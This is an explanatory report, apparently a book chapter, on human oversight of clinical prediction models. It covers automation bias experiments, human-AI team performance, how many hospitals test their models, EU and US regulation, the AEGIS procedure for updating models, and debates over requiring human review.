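Other experiments also find little benefit from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the model's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw images of what the model had relied on. The second increase was not significant.

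A hospital can test whether its staff use explanations by randomly shuffling the explanations for some cases without telling the clinicians, as *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* did for ten cases. If staff are as confident with shuffled explanations as with real ones, the explanations are reassuring them whatever the content.

### Automation bias

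Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious they look. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a rating for each one, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

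| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions best, but even they got more than half of those cases wrong. The study compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done alone. The 30% error rate in the study is also far higher than a hospital would normally accept. But a model can reach that rate on some group of patients after a shift, and staff who have had months of good suggestions would be in the same position as these radiologists after their first ten good ones.

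Training may not be enough to prevent this. In a 2025 preprint on automation bias, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a chatbot, which is a general-purpose system rather than a narrow one. Those who received correct advice scored 84.9%, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%.

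Relying on a model may also weaken the skills that a reviewer needs. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors did without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres began using AI to find polyps. Doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of these patients before the change and 22.4% afterwards. The doctors' workload and the mix of patients may also have changed, so the study can't prove that AI caused the decline.

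### When a person and a model do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that each measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the two together did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The shortfall against the better one was 0.23 standard deviations, which is small but unlikely to be due to chance. Explanations of the AI's output made no significant difference.

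Whether people and a model did better together than either did alone depended on which was more accurate to begin with. In one experiment, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, a model did so 73% of the time, and together they reached 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the model 73% and the combination 69%. People who are better at the task also seem to be better at judging when to trust the model.

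A model may make better decisions than the staff in its first year, when their corrections would mostly make its decisions worse. If conditions change, the model may be worse than the staff by its third year. Their corrections would then help, but only if they notice that the model has become worse than they are.

How the work is arranged also affects the result. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI chose which mammograms needed two readers and marked suspicious areas on the riskiest, but at least one radiologist still read every image. Screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with ordinary screening, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. The trial measured how the AI and radiologists performed together, which few hospitals do, but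 it did not test what happens when the model fails.

The best evidence that reviewers can catch a failing model comes from an accidental fault in a risk score used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there use the score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, and for a time a technical fault miscalculated some of its inputs. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and found that staff had been less likely to follow the score when it was wrong. Staff had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could see when a score did not fit. If the score had been wrong in the same direction for every family of one kind, the error would have been harder to spot.

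### What one reviewer can notice

Even an attentive reviewer sees too few cases to recognise most shifts. In the first chapter's example, a fall in prevalence from 10% to 5% cut the share of correct alerts from 47% to 30%. A nurse who handles ten alerts a week would expect about five to be correct before the change and three after it. But even without the change, three or fewer would be correct in nearly a quarter of weeks. A hospital that pooled 500 alerts would expect 235 to be correct before the change and 150 after it, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

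Reviewers may also have very little time. Knight, in *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, writes that an AI system at a large US health insurer may produce thousands of claim recommendations a day, and that reviewers look closely at the most complex and approve the rest as a batch. Knight writes for a company that serves health plans and so has a commercial interest, but simple arithmetic supports the point about time. If five people shared 2,000 recommendations over an eight-hour day, they would have 72 seconds for each one.

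A wrong target is even harder to notice in individual cases. A doctor looking at one patient's low predicted cost can't see that equally ill patients of another race scored higher. In the audit of the cost-based algorithm, the whole enrolment process, including doctors' review, corrected little or none of the bias.

### How many hospitals test their models

An institution has pooled data that a single reviewer lacks, but the data help only if it uses them. Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of US hospitals in *Health Affairs*, and *Moving beyond the benchmarks* gives the main results. Among hospitals that used predictive models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had tested them for bias. Well-funded hospitals tested more often than rural hospitals and those serving the poorest areas, so the patients who differ most from those in the developers'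 data are often the least protected.

The figures were higher in the 2024 round of the survey. The US health department's technology office reported that 82% of hospitals using such models tested for accuracy, 74% tested for bias and 79% monitored models after launch. Part of the difference may come from what counts as testing. Hospitals report what share of their models has had each kind of test. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* counts a hospital as testing only if it tested most or all of its models, while a looser count would include one that tested three out of ten. The answers are also self-reported, and a hospital could say yes after a single comparison with last year's records.

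Most hospitals did not build the models they use. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, hospitals that got AI from the supplier of their record software used about one more type of predictive tool, out of seven, than similar hospitals that did not. Hospitals that built their own used no more types than others. A hospital that buys a model can usually test its accuracy, but it may not know how the supplier defined the outcome it predicts.

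Less is known about staff involvement once a model is running. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the system after launch. Yesil concludes that oversight "vanishes" at launch, but the review can't establish that. Researchers often leave routine arrangements out of their papers, so some of these hospitals may have had an oversight committee that no paper mentioned.

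In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) distinguishes legal liability, professional accountability, institutional governance and regulation, and describes an "accountability vacuum" in which nobody clearly has the job of monitoring or correcting a system. A doctor may be answerable for the decision, the supplier for the software and the hospital for choosing it, while nobody checks whether the software's alerts still match patients' diagnoses.

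### What European and American rules require

The EU AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and systems that decide on credit, jobs or welfare. These duties did not yet apply in late 2026. An amending law moved them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices (*National Law Review*, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Medical devices are already subject to the EU's Medical Devices Regulation.

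In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers submit a "predetermined change control plan" describing the changes they expect to make, how they will test them and what the risks are. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again. The FDA's guidance on these plans, last revised in August 2025, is not legally binding.

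Two other American rules apply more widely. One requires certified health record software to show clinicians how its prediction tools work, though in December 2025 the health department proposed dropping much of this requirement. The other, a 2024 anti-discrimination rule, requires health providers to check their decision tools, a duty that took effect in May 2025.

| Rule | On changed data | On the choice of target |
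|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (human oversight) | Overseers must be able to spot anomalies, override the system and stop it | Nothing specific |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 (accuracy and robustness) | Accuracy must stay consistent through the system's life, and makers must limit feedback from biased outputs into later training | Nothing specific |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 (monitoring after sale) | Makers must collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use | Nothing specific |
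| FDA change plans | Makers may retrain within agreed limits | Changes must stay within the device's intended use |
| US record-software rule | Developers must describe how they monitor and update a tool | Developers must describe the output it produces |
| US anti-discrimination rule | Nothing specific | A general ban on discriminating through decision tools, which could cover a biased target |

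Within the AI Act, Article 10, on data, comes closest to addressing the choice of target. It requires makers to set out their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". A maker that trained a system on cost would have to write down its assumption that cost represents need, but somebody would still have to challenge that assumption.

Article 14 also says that overseers should stay aware of automation bias. The Pakistani trial suggests that awareness gives limited protection, since its doctors had trained for 20 hours. Article 26 focuses more on the organisation using the system. According to Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026), the organisation's duties include choosing overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitoring the system, and keeping its logs for at least six months. Six months of logs may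 not be enough to show a slow or seasonal decline.

None of these rules sets a limit on how much worse a model may get before someone has to act. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) notes that FDA guidance does not specify how to measure safety over time. In September 2025 the agency asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use and how to detect drift, which suggests that it had no settled method either. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 943 reports on 823 AI devices, which found that the agency's adverse event database has no way to record drift because a gradual loss of accuracy does not count as an adverse event.

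FDA clearance is also weak evidence that a device helps patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of the cleared devices to registered prospective trials. Some tools never go through clearance. Cognizant notes that Epic's sepsis model had none, so only the hospitals that used it were checking it.

### A worked procedure for updating a model

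AEGIS, a scheme from the Karolinska Institute in Sweden, turns these general duties into a sequence of decisions. It uses a training set that grows with each update, a fixed test set, and a batch of the newest patients. Each time a team retrains its model, the scheme runs four checks in order and stops at the first that applies. The figures come from a test on sepsis.

1. Reject the new version if it falls below a safety floor, such as catching 65% of sepsis patients.
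2. Send it to clinicians for review if it is barely above a floor, or if its sensitivity is more than 1.5 percentage points below that of the first approved version.
3. Approve it with closer monitoring if between 30% and 70% of the inputs have shifted, or if it does badly on measures such as fairness between groups.
4. Otherwise, approve it.

The scheme separately uses data from the newest patients to test the version already in use. It raises an alarm if that version scores below its own minimum, does much worse than on the fixed test set, or receives a batch in which more than 90% of the inputs have shifted.

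Afdideh and colleagues tested this scheme on public intensive-care records. The first six versions used patients from one hospital. The researchers then introduced problems to see whether the scheme would respond as intended.

| Version | New data | Sensitivity | Inputs that shifted | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Same hospital | 72–75% | 0% | Approve |
| 6 | A second hospital | 81% | 41% | Approve with monitoring |
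| 7 | Clean batch, but training data mixed between hospitals | 70.2% | 0% | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 patients with distorted measurements | 69.7% | 100% | Approve, with alarm |
| 9 | Clean batch | 82% | 3% | Approve |
| 10 | 25,000 corrupted records | 43% | 100% | Reject, with alarm |

Monitoring the AUROC would not have revealed the worst of these failures. Version 10 missed more than half of the sepsis patients because its scores no longer suited the threshold, but its AUROC stayed at about 0.91 because it still ranked patients well.

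Version 8 shows how much the details of such rules matter. The scheme approved it even though its sensitivity was lower than that of version 7, which went to clinicians for review. The second check, a comparison with the first version, would have caught it, but the full scheme skips that check when there is an alarm about the old model. Afdideh and colleagues reason that such an alarm strengthens the case for replacing it. That holds only if the new version performs better on the patients who set off the alarm, and approval did not require evidence of this.

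The scheme is also slow to react in small hospitals. The researchers compared batches of unaltered data from the two hospitals. The proportion of shifted inputs never reached the 30% threshold in batches of 100 patients, but reached it in 11% of batches of 200 and in all batches of 500. There were no false alarms. The change of hospital alone never shifted 90% of the inputs, so it would not have raised the alarm unless outcomes also showed that the model was doing badly.

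In a second test, on software that outlines brain tumours in scans, the scheme approved version 7 and rejected the next five because each scored lower on the fixed test set. But on the newest patients, the score had risen from 0.89 for version 7 to 0.93 for version 11, where 1 means perfect agreement with an expert's outline. The newer batches may have been easier. But if the mix of patients has changed for good, a fixed test set measures how well the software works on past patients rather than current ones. The scheme would have approved all five rejected versions if it had allowed a small drop, of about 0.019, on the fixed set.

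Afdideh and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme measures only covariate shift directly. It can detect concept shift through falling accuracy once doctors have confirmed the outcomes. It does not examine the target or how a team has set up the prediction, as the sepsis test shows. The sepsis model relied heavily on the length of each patient's stay, which nobody knows in advance, just as some of the hypothermia models relied on the length of the operation. The researchers say they used the model only to test the rules, but it was approved under those rules eight times.

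*Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* describes a more demanding alternative, a clinical trial that continues while the model changes. Some patients get care guided by the model and others get ordinary care, and the researchers add new versions of the model as they appear. If the model seems to harm one group of patients, the researchers stop using it for that group and retrain it. The trial measures whether patients do better, which tests against past records cannot do, but it needs many patients to detect harm in a small group.

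### Who can question the target

A careful institution can still test its models against the wrong thing. UC Davis Health, a health system in California, built a model to find patients who might benefit from a care manager by predicting hospital admissions and emergency visits over the next year. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* describes how the health system's researchers looked for unequal errors by comparing predicted with actual visits across race, gender and neighbourhood. The cost algorithm passed the same kind of test. The UC Davis check would find a model that underestimates one group's visits, but not one that predicts the visits correctly and still underestimates the group's need.

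*From Algorithm to Bedside* advises clinicians to ask what a model predicted and how its developers defined the label. They can ask this without any data, but they can seldom change the answer. Rambach, Gleim and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, reviewed 37 projects that involved clinical staff. Doctors took part in nearly all, nurses often and other professions only occasionally. Staff mostly helped to define requirements, fit the tool to their work and design its screens, though in several projects they also influenced the choice or labelling of data. The projects rarely discussed fairness or bias. Rambach and colleagues warn that consultation can be a formality that justifies decisions already made.

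In 2021 a US health agency emailed about 170,000 people and organisations to invite comments on race and ethnicity in medical algorithms, and received 42 responses, mostly from organisations. In *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*, Jain, Brooks and colleagues (2023) found a common view among the responses that clinicians were only partly aware of possible bias in these tools and patients were largely unaware of it. Those who replied probably cared more about the subject than most.

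It can be hard even to find out that a product uses AI, which makes it harder for patient groups to question it. Newsbeast, a Greek news site, reports on a study of 1,546 medical software products in the EU's device database. The researchers found evidence of AI in 386 of them, but the database itself showed that only 28 used it.

Some people have a formal right to intervene. *RISED* (2026) notes that German works councils, which represent employees, have a say over software that monitors staff, so a hospital may need their agreement before it uses some clinical AI. That right is meant to protect workers rather than patients. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, people will be able to ask for an explanation of some decisions that rely on high-risk systems, but explaining why a patient scored low on predicted cost does not justify the choice to predict cost. Amsterdam's Participation Council went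 further and objected to the whole welfare project, but it could only advise.

### Green's argument against mandated review

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that required or encouraged people to oversee algorithms in government. He concluded that most people can't do what the policies ask because, as the experiments suggest, they follow bad advice, override good advice, and often can't tell the two apart.

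Green also argues that such policies can do harm. Requiring a person to review every decision lets an agency buy a doubtful system and describe it as safe. When the system fails, the agency and the supplier can blame the employee who approved the output. He proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all, then show by experiment that the proposed oversight works, and then get public approval.

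Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires a doctor to review certain claims before a health insurer can deny them. Whether that protects patients depends on how many claims each doctor has to review per day and whether doctors face consequences for refusing to sign a denial.

There is still a good case for keeping reviewers. Staff in Allegheny County caught wrong scores because they had information that the model lacked. Reviewers can also raise concerns that no statistical test would. The University of Michigan, for example, switched off its sepsis alerts after nurses complained about them. Green's alternative depends on institutions testing their systems, which many American hospitals did not do in 2023. Removing reviewers before those hospitals start testing would leave their patients with no check on the systems' errors.

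The two positions are compatible if an institution treats its reviewers as part of the system and measures how often they catch errors. A hospital could mix 50 past cases with known wrong predictions into staff training and count how many the staff correct. If they correct 30, their catch rate is 60%, give or take about 14 percentage points. The hospital could use that rate to decide whether to rely on review, give staff more time or withdraw the model. However, if the hospital takes the correct answers from the recorded target, it will mark staff who object to the target as wrong.
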